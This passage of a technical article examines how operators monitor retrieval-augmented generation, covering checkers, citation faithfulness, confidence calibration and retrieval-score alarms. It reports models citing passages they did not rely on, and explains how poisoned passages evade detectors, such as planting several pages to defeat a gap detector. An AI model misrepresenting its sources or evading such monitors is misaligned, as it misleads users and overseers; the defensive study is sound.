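Refusals are a poor warning sign of a single bad passage. The model declined in 34.8% of runs with one edited passage and in 31.3% of runs with none. Refusals can also contain false information, since 57.6% of the answers that repeated a false value also declined to commit. A monitor that treats every refusal as harmless would miss these answers, and the customer would still read the wrong figure.

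An earlier version of the paper included a crude groundedness check, which labelled an answer unsupported when fewer than 30% of its words appeared in the passages the generator had received. As Fasolino edited more passages, the share of answers labelled unsupported fell from 28.9% to 12.2%, which made the system look more reliable under attack. But the check counted refusals as supported and also credited answers for copying the edited text. He has since withdrawn the claim.

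An operator can avoid the copying problem by comparing the answer with the original passage in the index as well as with the text in the prompt. If the index gives 30 days and the prompt gives 90, the difference shows that the passage was edited. This check requires a record of both versions, and it doesn't help with passage C, which was already wrong in the index.

### How accurate the checkers are

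*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) tested checkers on RAGTruth, a collection of generated answers in which people marked the words that the source didn't support. The paper's detector, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with extra training, classifies each answer as a whole. It flagged 916 of 2,700 answers, 740 of them correctly, for a precision of 80.8% and a recall of 78.5%. These results come from the best of five training runs, one of which produced no usable output.

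These figures depend on a test set in which 34.9% of the answers contain unsupported content. The detector wrongly flagged 176 of the 1,757 clean answers, a false positive rate of 10%. If only 2% of the shop's answers contained unsupported content, the same detector's precision would be about 14%.

A second model, Qwen-2.5-32B, then checked the flagged answers claim by claim. It read the source and answered yes or no to whether the source supported the claim, and the researchers turned its token probabilities into a score:

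$$P(\text{support}) = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

The verifier flagged a claim as unsupported when its score fell below 0.5. Of the 6,921 claims matched to the human marks, it flagged 2,584, and 1,035 of those were unsupported. Its precision was 40.1% and its recall was 85.8%. It ranked claims well, with an AUROC of 0.881, but more than half of its flags were false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised precision only to 46.4% and reduced recall to 78.9%.

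False alarms do more harm when a system acts on them automatically. Mulakkayala and colleagues deleted, replaced or rewrote the claims that their verifier rejected, and this changed 83.5% of the flagged answers that people had marked as clean. They also had three language models judge complete answers. Before any repair, the judges correctly passed only 25.6%, 21.6% and 2.3% of the clean answers. The detector had already wrongly flagged these answers, so they were probably harder than average, but a judge that rejects nearly all of them is useless as a second opinion.

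Newer models may check answers with better precision and recall, raising fewer false alarms on well-supported answers and missing fewer invented claims. They still would not catch the "90 days" answer, because even a perfect verifier would pass it.

### Citations the model did not rely on

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also influenced what the model wrote. For example, a model may state from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite a retrieved page that agrees. That citation is correct but doesn't show where the statement came from.

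To look for such behaviour, the researchers took short phrases from answers by Command R+, which its developer trained for RAG. They appended each phrase to a different document and ran the question again. The original source usually remained in the prompt, so a model that cited the documents it used should seldom have switched to the altered one. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document in 12% of cases if that document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the first answer had cited it for something else.

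Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and added a control. They subtracted the rate at which the model cites a passage anyway from the rate at which it cites the passage with the planted words:

$$\text{attributable rate} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{not planted})$$

The rate for relevant but uncited passages was 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% on three Wikipedia-based question sets and 2.9% on a set based on web pages. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article about him. After the researchers added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary.

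The control matters most for passages that the first answer already cited for something else. The model cited these in 79% to 90% of cases with the planted words, but it also cited all of them without the planted words, because the researchers had chosen only passages that it cited. Wallat and colleagues report 55% for this variant without such a control, so their figure is hard to interpret. Their 57% is harder to dismiss, but it comes from another model and leaves out runs in which the phrase didn't reappear. For a small model, one citation in seven is a better estimate than one in two.

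Even that number needs care, because the planted words give the altered passage some apparent support for the claim. The test therefore shows that citations move easily, but not that the original citation was false. Wallat and colleagues also acknowledge that their test assumes the added text doesn't change how the model reaches the answer.

This matters when an engineer uses citations to find the document at fault. Suppose a second outdated page also gave 90 days, and the generator used passage C but cited the second page. The citation check would pass, and the engineer would delete the cited page but leave passage C in the index.

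### Answers that mention the conflict

A monitor might treat an answer that mentions conflicting sources as safer because it looks more careful. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with six scripted conversations about health, technical safety, finance and the environment. The retrieved documents accumulated from turn to turn, and some contained misleading claims. The user asked the model to reconcile the evidence in the third turn and to recommend an action in the fourth. The researchers searched the third answer for words such as "however" and "conflicting", and a small judge model rated how dangerous the fourth was.

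| Model | Acknowledges conflict | Same, without counting "however" | Dangerous advice, by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | 21% | 67% |
| Llama-3-8B | 24% | 11% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 12% | 4% | 18% |

Qwen2.5-7B acknowledged conflict and gave dangerous advice most often, while Mistral-7B did both least often. This comparison is weak evidence because the judge often mistook a discussion of risk for a dangerous recommendation. On a sample of 194 responses, people rated 15% as dangerous and the judge rated 41% as dangerous. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.12 between the judge and people, compared with 0.66 between two people. The judge also ranked the models quite differently from the human raters.

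The human labels provide better evidence. In a larger sample of 450 pairs of responses, people rated 15% of Qwen2.5-7B's recommendations and 6% of Mistral-7B's as dangerous, so these two models ranked in the same order as before. The researchers also compared answers from the same model with and without an acknowledgement, which is more useful for monitoring. In all four models, the rate of dangerous advice differed by at most 2.2 percentage points. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect, but it gives no reason to treat an answer as safer because it contains an acknowledgement.

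Prompting the models to address the conflict had mixed results. When the researchers told Qwen2.5-7B that it could express uncertainty, its acknowledgements of the conflict rose to 87%, and the human-rated danger fell from 15% to 8%. The same instruction raised Llama-3-8B's acknowledgements to 92%, but the judge rated its advice slightly more dangerous than before. Operators would have to test such a prompt on their own models.

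These are small models from 2023 and 2024, but larger systems make related mistakes. *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, added one plausible document with a false conclusion to tasks that the agents could otherwise solve. The agents often adopted that conclusion, sometimes after retrieving decisive evidence against it.

In the shop example, the assistant might write, "Our pages mention both 30 and 90 days; however, you can return your laptop within 90 days." Mentioning both figures helps a little, because a careful customer might call to ask. But it would be a mistake to set the monitor to check the answer less strictly for that reason.

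### What these checks catch

Answer checks work best when the generator writes something that the retrieved documents don't contain. If the retriever returns nothing useful and the generator guesses, a groundedness check can catch the guess because no document supports it. The check can also catch a generator that ignores good passages and writes an unsupported answer such as "60 days". The testing guide *AI Assurance* gives the example of an answer that adds a medical warning found in none of the retrieved documents.

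Feedback from these checks can also improve answers. In *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, a program compared a model's claims with structured data, then gave the model a list of its errors and omissions so it could try again. The share of gpt-5.4-mini's claims that were correct rose from 0.640 to 0.881.

Some checks don't need a model. A program can look up whether a cited document exists, and Wallat and colleagues consider invented references relatively easy to spot. A program can also search the retrieved passages for every number in the answer.

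Counting refusals helps find gaps in a collection. When Fasolino gave his model three true but off-topic passages, it declined to answer all 147 times, although it answered 83.7% of the questions correctly without any documents. If refusals about laptops suddenly rose, the shop would know that its search had stopped finding the right pages, even if it didn't know why.

Reference answers are still useful after launch if the operator keeps a fixed list of test questions. The shop could ask its assistant about laptop returns every night and compare the reply with the current policy. That test would catch the expired holiday offer even if passage C fully supported the answer. It would miss a false page about any product the list didn't cover.

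## Confidence scores

The shop's system reported a confidence of 0.97 with its answer of "90 days". A system can produce such a score by using token probabilities, measuring agreement between repeated answers, or prompting the model to rate its confidence. None of these methods needs a reference answer, so an operator can score every live request. Low scores can flag corrupted retrieval only if the resulting answers tend to score lower than those from clean retrieval, but answers based on poisoned documents have tended to score higher.

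### Three kinds of score

The simplest score is the average probability that the generator assigned to the tokens it wrote. For an answer with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$ and a prompt $X$, which includes the retrieved passages, Ren and colleagues compute

$$P_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, X).$$

Perplexity combines the same probabilities through their logarithms:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, X)\Big)$$

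Perplexity equals 1 when every token had a probability of 1, and it rises as the probabilities fall. If the generator gave "90" a probability of 0.96 and "days" 0.98, the mean probability is 0.97 and the perplexity is about 1.03. An average can hide a low probability for the one token that matters. If the generator writes "You can return your laptop within 90 days", with one token per word, and gives "90" a probability of 0.5 and every other word 0.99, the mean is still 0.93.

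Entropy also takes into account the tokens that the generator could have written but didn't. If the candidates for the next token have probabilities $p_i$, then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

This is 0 when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens.

To measure agreement, the system generates several answers to the same prompt, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and compares them. Comparing strings would count "90 days" and "ninety days" as a disagreement. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping answers with the same meaning, then computing entropy from each group's share of the answers. Nine answers of 90 days and one of 30 days give an entropy of 0.33, and ten of 90 days give 0. The method requires multiple samples, as *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out, so the shop would pay for ten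 answers to score one.

Stated confidence is a percentage that the model adds to its answer when prompted. In a variant called P(True), the model is asked whether its answer is true, and a score is computed from the probabilities of "True" and "False". Mulakkayala and colleagues' verifier did the same with "Yes" and "No".

A model can state its confidence as a percentage through any commercial interface, but that figure is often a poor guide to whether the answer is right. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model's stated confidence before extra training averaged about 0.93 on correct answers and 0.84 on wrong ones. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found no clear difference in confidence between correct and wrong answers. The problem persists in newer models. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier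 models on guessing an author's age, and for five of them stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher on wrong answers. That task is narrow and involves no retrieval, but the result is a reason to test stated confidence before using it.

### Calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if its values match how often the answers are right. Of all answers with a confidence of 0.8, 80% should be correct. To measure the deviation, researchers sort $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

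$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that are correct, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. If every answer had a confidence of 0.97 but only 70% were correct, the ECE would be 0.27.

A calibrated score can still be useless for monitoring. A system that is right 70% of the time and always reports 0.7 has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0, yet its score is the same for right and wrong answers. Researchers therefore also report AUROC. In work on calibration, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so it doesn't measure how well the score detects corrupted retrieval.

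Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, measured the ECE and AUROC of stated confidence for four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models answered questions using three retrieved Wikipedia passages. Averaged over four sets of questions, the ECE ranged from 0.41 to 0.58 and the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.68, depending on the model and the retriever. At the highest AUROC, a correct answer received a higher confidence score than a wrong one about two times in three.

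### Certainty given the documents

Even with better calibration, confidence scores would not check whether the documents in the prompt are true. Julka's unanimous wrong answers showed this for agreement, and it also applies to the generator's probabilities and stated percentages. When passage C is in the prompt and the generator assigns a high probability to "90", it has read the passage correctly. A stated percentage is more text generated from the same prompt. All three kinds of score measure how strongly the prompt and the model's training favor one answer, and a false document can have as strong an effect as a true one.

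This can happen even when a score is perfectly calibrated over the shop's whole traffic. Among the answers with a particular confidence $s$,

$$P(\text{right} \mid s) = P(\text{right} \mid s, \text{clean})\,P(\text{clean} \mid s) + P(\text{right} \mid s, \text{corrupted})\,P(\text{corrupted} \mid s).$$

Suppose that 2% of the answers with a confidence of 0.97 come from corrupted retrieval. If 98.9% of the answers from clean retrieval are right, but only 5% of those from corrupted retrieval are, then 97% are right overall. The score would pass a calibration test even though it is far too high for the answers from corrupted retrieval. If a bad index update raised the corrupted share to 20%, only about 80% of the answers would be right, but the system would still report 0.97 for each of them.

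### Confidence under poisoning

Ren and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers from clean and poisoned retrieval. They used questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, a test set whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Each clean prompt contained five retrieved documents. To poison a prompt, they replaced two of these with documents created using PoisonedRAG, a published attack. They generated ten answers for each question.

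Poisoned answers had a higher mean token probability than clean ones, and the probabilities varied less. The ten answers to a poisoned question were also more similar to each other. The paper plots these differences but gives no numbers, so their size is hard to judge. It attributes them to the attacker's aim of making one particular answer likely.

The choice of questions may also have contributed to the gap between clean and poisoned confidence. For a clean answer in this test set, the model had to combine facts from separate articles, while a planted document can state the false answer directly. The gap may be smaller on a question like the one about laptop returns, because the correct page states its answer just as plainly.

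Documents that no one planted can have a similar effect. In *LODESTAR*, Hsu, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ordinary retrieved passages one at a time, ten for each of 5,008 questions. Two judge models agreed that 28.9% of the passages were misleading. The average entropy of the first answer token was 1.22 on these passages and 1.33 on the rest, so the model was slightly more certain when given a misleading passage.

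Hsu and colleagues then tested a rule that keeps the answer with the lowest entropy among the ten. The rule chose a misleading passage 30.3% of the time, slightly more often than random selection would. Answers still improved overall, with F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, rising from 0.477 for the retriever's top passage to 0.515. The rule helped the system avoid passages that left the model uncertain, but not misleading ones.

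### High confidence as an alarm

If poisoned answers are unusually confident, an operator could raise an alarm when confidence is unusually high. Reversing a detector in this way turns an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7, so a signal that points the wrong way can still be useful. The finding by Ren and colleagues rules out only detectors that treat low confidence as suspicious, though they conclude that poisoning makes uncertainty-based detection ineffective.

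An alarm on high confidence would also go off on the answers that the system handles best. When several correct passages state the return period clearly, the generator should assign almost all the probability to the right number, and ten samples should agree. How many of these good answers the alarm would flag depends on how much the two confidence distributions overlap, which a difference in averages doesn't determine. The paper's main comparison includes chat models asked to spot poisoning and three published detectors, but no detector that uses confidence alone, so it gives no AUROC for the reversed test.

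Even a fairly good result would leave too many false alarms. Suppose 80% of poisoned answers and 40% of clean ones had confidence scores above 0.95. An alarm that flagged every answer above that threshold would have an AUROC of 0.70. If 100 of 100,000 requests were poisoned, it would catch 80 of them but also flag 39,960 clean ones, so its precision would be 0.2%.

An attacker could probably also lower the confidence on purpose, for instance by planting one page that gives 90 days and another that gives 85. The customer would still get a wrong answer, but the generator would have lower confidence in either number. High confidence may still be useful as one input among several, for example when the retrieved passages disagree, but the monitor has to read the passages to detect the disagreement.

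### Irrelevant, missing and conflicting documents

When documents are off topic, incomplete or openly contradictory, a careful reader would become less sure. Language models sometimes do and sometimes don't.

Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, measured the uncertainty of two older models on 3,000 questions from PopQA, a test set about less famous people and things. Two of their measures use ten sampled answers and are higher when the model is less certain. Predictive entropy is the average of $-\ln P(r \mid X)$ over the sampled answers $r$, and disagreement is one minus the average similarity between pairs of answers.

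| Model and measure | No document | Irrelevant document | Keyword search | Relevant document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, predictive entropy | 1.29 | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B, predictive entropy | 1.51 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 7B, disagreement | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B, disagreement | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Adding a document made both Llama 2 and Mistral more certain, even when the document was irrelevant to the question. Mistral's answers agreed with each other more when it was given an irrelevant document than when it was given real search results. Llama 2's predictive entropy rose slightly, from 0.897 to 0.909, on questions where an irrelevant document left its answer unchanged. The overall fall in entropy must therefore come from questions where the answer changed.

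The researchers also set out rules for how uncertainty should change, including that it should rise if retrieval turns a right answer into a wrong one. Where keyword search did this to Llama 2's answers, disagreement instead fell from 0.320 to 0.128. It also fell, from 0.286 to 0.101, where the model gave the same wrong answer before and after retrieval.

Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on stated confidence. They gave two models a passage with the correct answer, either alone or with two extra passages. When the extra passages supported a false answer, average confidence stayed about the same, but expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 31.6% for one model and 35.1% for the other. When the extra passages were irrelevant, or on topic but unhelpful, the models became more confident. An operator monitoring average confidence would have seen little change or an apparent improvement.

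In *URAG*, Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) found that irrelevant documents can instead make a system less certain. They turned eight datasets into multiple-choice questions and measured uncertainty by counting the options each system couldn't rule out, using a threshold set on held-out questions. In one test, they added ten random documents to the ten retrieved ones. Most systems became less accurate and less certain on two of three tasks. Little changed on the third, where the model did well without documents.

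The results may differ because Liu and colleagues asked for a stated percentage and added two passages, while Nguyen and colleagues used the probabilities of the options and added ten. Whatever the reason, an operator can't assume that irrelevant documents will lower the score, so she has to test her own generator with the score she uses and the number of passages she normally retrieves.

When the needed document is missing, the safest response is to decline to answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that models decline less often once they have any documents. In one comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined all questions without retrieval but only 18.6% with it. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share fell from 84.1% to 52%. Some of this drop is desirable, because the documents often contained the answer. But when they didn't, the models often gave a wrong answer instead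 of declining.

To separate these cases, Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question. A model prompted with this definition and one example labelled 93% of 115 test cases correctly without seeing a reference answer. The definition deliberately allows the supported answer to be false, so passage C alone would be sufficient. The shop's full set of five passages would be insufficient because they contradict each other. One of the cheaper raters in the paper splits the context into pieces of 1,600 tokens and accepts the whole if any one piece is sufficient. In a longer prompt, it could miss a contradiction between passages in different pieces.

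### When a threshold is worth having

A threshold on low confidence doesn't help with passage C, but it is still useful for catching guesses. If the shop's search finds nothing about a product and the generator makes up a return period, the ten samples may well disagree. The system can then search again or pass the question to an employee, and a false alarm does little harm.

A confidence score can work better when combined with information about the documents. Joren and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts wrong answers from the model's self-rated confidence and the label for whether the context is sufficient. The system declines to answer when the predicted chance of a wrong answer is high enough. For Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA, another test set that requires several facts, accuracy on the questions it still answered rose by more than 10% at the strictest settings. On MuSiQue,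 a harder set, the label added nothing for this model. Declining every question with insufficient context would be too strict, since the models answered 35% to 62% of those correctly.

Soudani and colleagues correct the uncertainty score itself. They run the question with and without documents, giving answers $r_2$ and $r_1$, and multiply the uncertainty of $r_2$ by

$$k_4 - \big[k_1 E(r_1, r_2) + k_2 R(r_1) + k_3 R(r_2)\big].$$

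$E$ measures whether the two answers mean the same thing, and $R$ measures how well the documents support an answer. With the paper's best support checker, the weights $k_1$ to $k_4$ are 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 and 1.20. This raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.64 to 0.72 with Llama 2 on PopQA.

But the method assumes that the documents are true and don't contradict each other. Suppose passage C is the only relevant passage in the prompt, and the model had guessed 14 days without documents. Then $E$ and $R(r_1)$ are about 0 and $R(r_2)$ is about 1, so the correction multiplies the uncertainty of "90 days" by 0.30, compared with 1.20 for an answer with no support. The correction makes the false answer look more certain because it builds a groundedness check into the confidence score.

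Operators who can retrain their generator can also train it to fall back on its own knowledge, and its confidence in that knowledge, when the documents conflict. Liu and colleagues did this with about 2,000 examples. With a real retriever, the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.47 to 0.19 and its AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.81. The shop's model has no knowledge of the return policy, so after such training it should report low confidence when the retrieved passages give both 30 and 90 days. If the retriever returns only passage C, there is no conflict to detect. The researchers haven't tested the method on models larger than 8 billion parameters.

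Without retraining, an operator can still adjust the scores after the fact. A common method, Platt scaling, fits a curve that turns a raw score $s$ into an estimated chance of being right:

$$P(\text{right} \mid s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as + b)}}$$

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) fits $a$ and $b$ separately for each dataset, using the first 30% of that dataset's answers. An operator can do the same for each retrieval condition. The shop could take several hundred questions with known answers and run them four times: with the normal index, with the page that holds the answer removed, with a contradicting page added, and with the right page replaced by a false one. The shop would then mark each answer right or wrong and fit one curve for each run.

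To accept only answers with an estimated 95% chance of being right, the shop would set the threshold at $s = (2.94 - b)/a$, where 2.94 is the logarithm of 0.95/0.05. If $a$ is close to 0 in some condition, confidence barely predicts whether an answer is right there, and no threshold will help. The shop should check each threshold on questions it didn't use for fitting, and fit the curves again after any change to the model, the prompt or the retriever. Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, found a similar dependence for thresholds on retrieval scores. The statistical guarantee for those thresholds failed where the retriever missed the right documents.

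On live traffic, the monitor has to choose which curve to apply. It can often detect that the passages contain different numbers or that none of them answers the question, but it can't detect that the only relevant passage is false. It would treat that request as normal and use the wrong curve. The fourth test run can't fix this, but the shop can use it to estimate how many such answers would pass.

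## Retrieval scores and the record of what was retrieved

The search software scores every passage it returns before the generator writes anything. Logging these scores adds almost no overhead. If the search found nothing useful, the scores may be low enough to show it. But they don't help detect passage C, because it scored higher than the correct passages. To find out whether a passage is stale or planted, an operator needs to know where it came from, when it changed and who could edit it.

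### What the scores measure

The embedding model computes the question's vector and each passage's vector separately, and a similarity score, such as the shop's cosine, measures how close the two are. Passages that differ only in a number can therefore have nearly the same vector and nearly the same score.

A keyword score rewards passages that contain the question's words. The most common formula, BM25, adds up a term for each word $t$ in question $q$:

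$$\text{BM25}(q,d) = \sum_{t \in q} \text{IDF}(t)\,\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d) + k_1\big(1 - b + b\,\ell_d/\bar{\ell}\,\big)}$$

Here $f(t,d)$ is the number of times the word occurs in passage $d$, $\ell_d$ is the passage's length, $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length, and $k_1$ and $b$ are constants. IDF gives rare words more weight. If $n$ of the $N$ passages in the index contain the word, a common version of IDF is $\ln\big(1 + \frac{N-n+0.5}{n+0.5}\big)$.

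A reranker is a model that scores a passage by processing it together with the question. This takes more computation, so systems usually rerank only a shortlist. Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026), in *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used a reranker called MonoT5 to reorder the top 100 BM25 passages. A good reranker could demote a passage that discusses laptop returns without giving the return period. But the reranker has no access to the shop's current policy, so it has no basis for demoting passage C.

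Retrieval scores have no common scale. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, BM25 has no fixed upper limit, and a reranker's range depends on its training. Signals computed from the scores don't transfer well between retrievers either. Tian and colleagues tested whether the spread of the scores predicted answer quality on 3,610 questions. The correlation was 0.06 with BM25 and 0.12 with E5, an embedding retriever, but −0.13 after reranking. All three correlations are weak, but because the sign changes, an alarm tuned on one retriever could flag better answers more often than worse ones on another.

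A passage's score can also change while its text stays the same. Suppose 10 of the shop's 1,000 passages contain the word "laptop", and the shop adds 400 more that do. The IDF of "laptop" falls from 4.6 to 1.2, which lowers the keyword score of every old passage that contains it. A new embedding model changes all the similarity scores. Scores in a log are therefore hard to interpret unless the log also records the retriever, the embedding model and the index version.

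### Signals from one list of scores

The simplest signal is the top score. Other signals measure how scores vary across the list, such as the gap between neighbouring ranks and the spread, usually calculated as the standard deviation of the top scores. Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, also test the average of the top scores minus a score for the whole collection, which stands in for the score of irrelevant text.

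The table gives these signals for the laptop request and two variations, assuming the next three passages in the index score 0.57, 0.55 and 0.54.

| Signal | As retrieved | Without the false passage C | Without A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top score | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Gap between ranks 1 and 2 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Average of five | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Spread | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

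If the index had no passage about laptop returns, the top score would fall to 0.62 and all five scores would be nearly equal, because the passages would be about equally irrelevant. A threshold of 0.7 on the top score would detect this. Passage C, which is false, instead raises the top score and the average, so a monitor that treats high scores as healthy would rate the retrieval slightly better with passage C than without it.

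A system with a reranker can also measure how much the order changes. Dado and colleagues use rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of the list:

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1} A_d$$

$A_d$ is the share of passages that the two lists have in common in their first $d$ places, and $p$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight falls. If a reranker moved passage C from first to third place, $A_1$ would be 0, $A_2$ would be one half, and the rest would be 1. If the reranker left C in first place, the overlap would be perfect. A low overlap suggests that the original ranking was poor.

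### Changes over time

An operator can repeat a question and measure the overlap, which is the share of distinct passages that appear in both sets of results. When the shop published its holiday offer in November, passage C entered the top five and replaced the passage that scored 0.57. The old and new results shared four of six distinct passages, an overlap of 0.67. An alarm then would have been false, because the offer was real. By February the answer was wrong, but the retriever still returned the same five passages as in December, so the overlap was 1. Measuring overlap can reveal a newly planted page, but it can miss an outdated one because a page can become outdated without any change to the index.

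Score drift is a change in the distribution of scores across many requests. Suppose top scores have a long-run average of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.08. The average top score over 1,000 independent requests then has a standard error of about 0.0025, so a fall to 0.78 is very unlikely to be chance. LlamaIndex lists abnormally low scores across all queries as a symptom of mismatched embedding models. It recommends storing the model's name with the index and running a known-good query after each deployment.

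Drift can also have harmless causes, such as customers asking about a new product line. A fixed set of test questions helps distinguish these from retrieval faults. If scores also fall on the fixed questions, the cause is probably in the index or the search software. A single false page has almost no effect on the average score. Passage C raised the top score for one question by 0.02, which changes an average over 1,000 requests by 0.00002.

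### How well the scores predict trouble

On ordinary documents, retrieval scores only weakly predict whether retrieval is useful. Dado and colleagues measured how much retrieval improved the answers of two language models on three sets of 3,600 questions. Signals based on the size and spread of the scores mostly had correlations of 0.1 to 0.2 with the improvement, and a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variance. The overlap between the retrieved list and a reranked list did better, reaching about 0.3 with BM25, but its advantage was smaller with E5. A supervised model that used the text of the question and passages reached up to 0.50. Tian and colleagues found that the top score had similarly weak correlations with answer quality, of 0.16 to 0.23. Both studies used Wikipedia passages that nobody had corrupted, so they measured whether retrieval was useful, not whether its content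 was false.

Planted passages can leave a clearer pattern. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested detectors based on the gap and the spread. They set each threshold on 500 clean questions to allow about 1% false positives, then used PoisonedRAG to attack 100 questions from each of two sets. The system retrieved five passages per question. The table shows how many answers contained the attacker's chosen text and how many of those each detector stopped.

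| Question set and attack | Answers with the attacker's text | Stopped by gap | Stopped by spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, one planted passage | 60 | 59 | 59 |
| HotpotQA, five planted passages | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural Questions, one planted passage | 64 | 32 | 36 |
| Natural Questions, five planted passages | 92 | 1 | 1 |

The gap detector probably fails against five planted passages because they score about the same as each other, whereas a single planted passage scores well above its neighbours. An attacker can therefore defeat the detector by adding more pages. It still failed when the researchers changed the similarity measure and encoded all passages at the same maximum length, and when they changed the generator to Mistral-7B.

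The shop's request wouldn't trigger this alarm even with one false passage, because the correct passage A scores only 0.02 lower. If 100 of 100,000 requests were poisoned, about ten in eleven alarms would be false even at the best detection rate in the table.

Some of the success in detecting single passages may also come from how the attack writes them. Kumar and Sahaym found that PoisonedRAG's released code copies the target question into every planted passage, so the passages match the question unusually closely. When they deleted the copied question, the retriever still returned 93% of the passages, but RAGuard, a filter whose tests include similarity to the question, missed 76.3% of the poisoned passages, up from 19.1%.

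*Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, a 2025 paper on detecting poisoned documents, warns that relying on embeddings alone risks confusing poisoned documents with relevant ones. Its plot of the embedding space shows many poisoned documents close to the questions they target, where an honest page that answers the question should also be. A passage's rank also doesn't show that the generator used it. In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) found that generators often ignore the top-ranked document.

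### Documents the retriever never finds

The scores describe the passages the retriever returned, so they are weak evidence of whether it missed a better one. Suppose the shop has a correct page on laptop returns, but the retriever ranks it 40th and returns a page on tablet returns with a score of 0.78. That score looks good, and the monitor has no score for the laptop page.

Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, call such cases blind spots, where something relevant to the query has a vector too far from the query's vector. To measure them, they sampled people, places and other entities from Wikidata, a public database of linked facts, and used the first paragraph of each one's Wikipedia article. For each target entity $x$, they took the entities linked to it, $\mathcal{T}_x$, as queries. A query about Romanesque architecture, for example, should retrieve a church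 built in that style. The retriever ranked the target among 799 entities with no direct link to the query. The Retrieval Probability Score (RPS) is the share of queries for which the target reached the top $k$:

$$\text{RPS}_k(x) \approx \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}_x|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}_x} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{rank}(x \mid t) \le k\big]$$

With $k = 50$, Contriever, a widely used retriever, averaged about 0.11. Random ranking would give 50 out of 800, or about 0.06. This test is harder than most customer questions because entities linked in a database can be only loosely related. Still, it shows that a retriever can miss many related entities even when it returns 50 results.

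The researchers could partly predict the blind spots before indexing. They trained small models to estimate an entity's RPS from its vector alone, and the estimates correlated with the measured values at roughly 0.65 to 0.80. Their system, ARGUS, flags names in a document that have an estimated RPS below 0.3, looks them up in a reference collection, and adds versions of the document with short explanations to the index. Averaged over eight retrievers and three benchmarks, this raised nDCG, a ranking measure from 0 to 100, by 3.4 points for the top five results and 4.5 for the top ten. Scores remained low on the hardest benchmark, BRIGHT, which has questions that require reasoning. The best retriever reached 17.3 there for the top five.

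The shop could use a similar audit to find product names that its retriever handles badly, provided it has reference text to explain them. It could also keep a list of test questions, each with the identifier of the page it should retrieve. A search that doesn't return the expected page is direct evidence of a missing document. For live requests, LlamaIndex advises inspecting the full ranked list for relevant passages that rank too low. This can reveal a relevant page in seventh place, but not one that the indexing program discarded.

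### A threshold with a statistical guarantee

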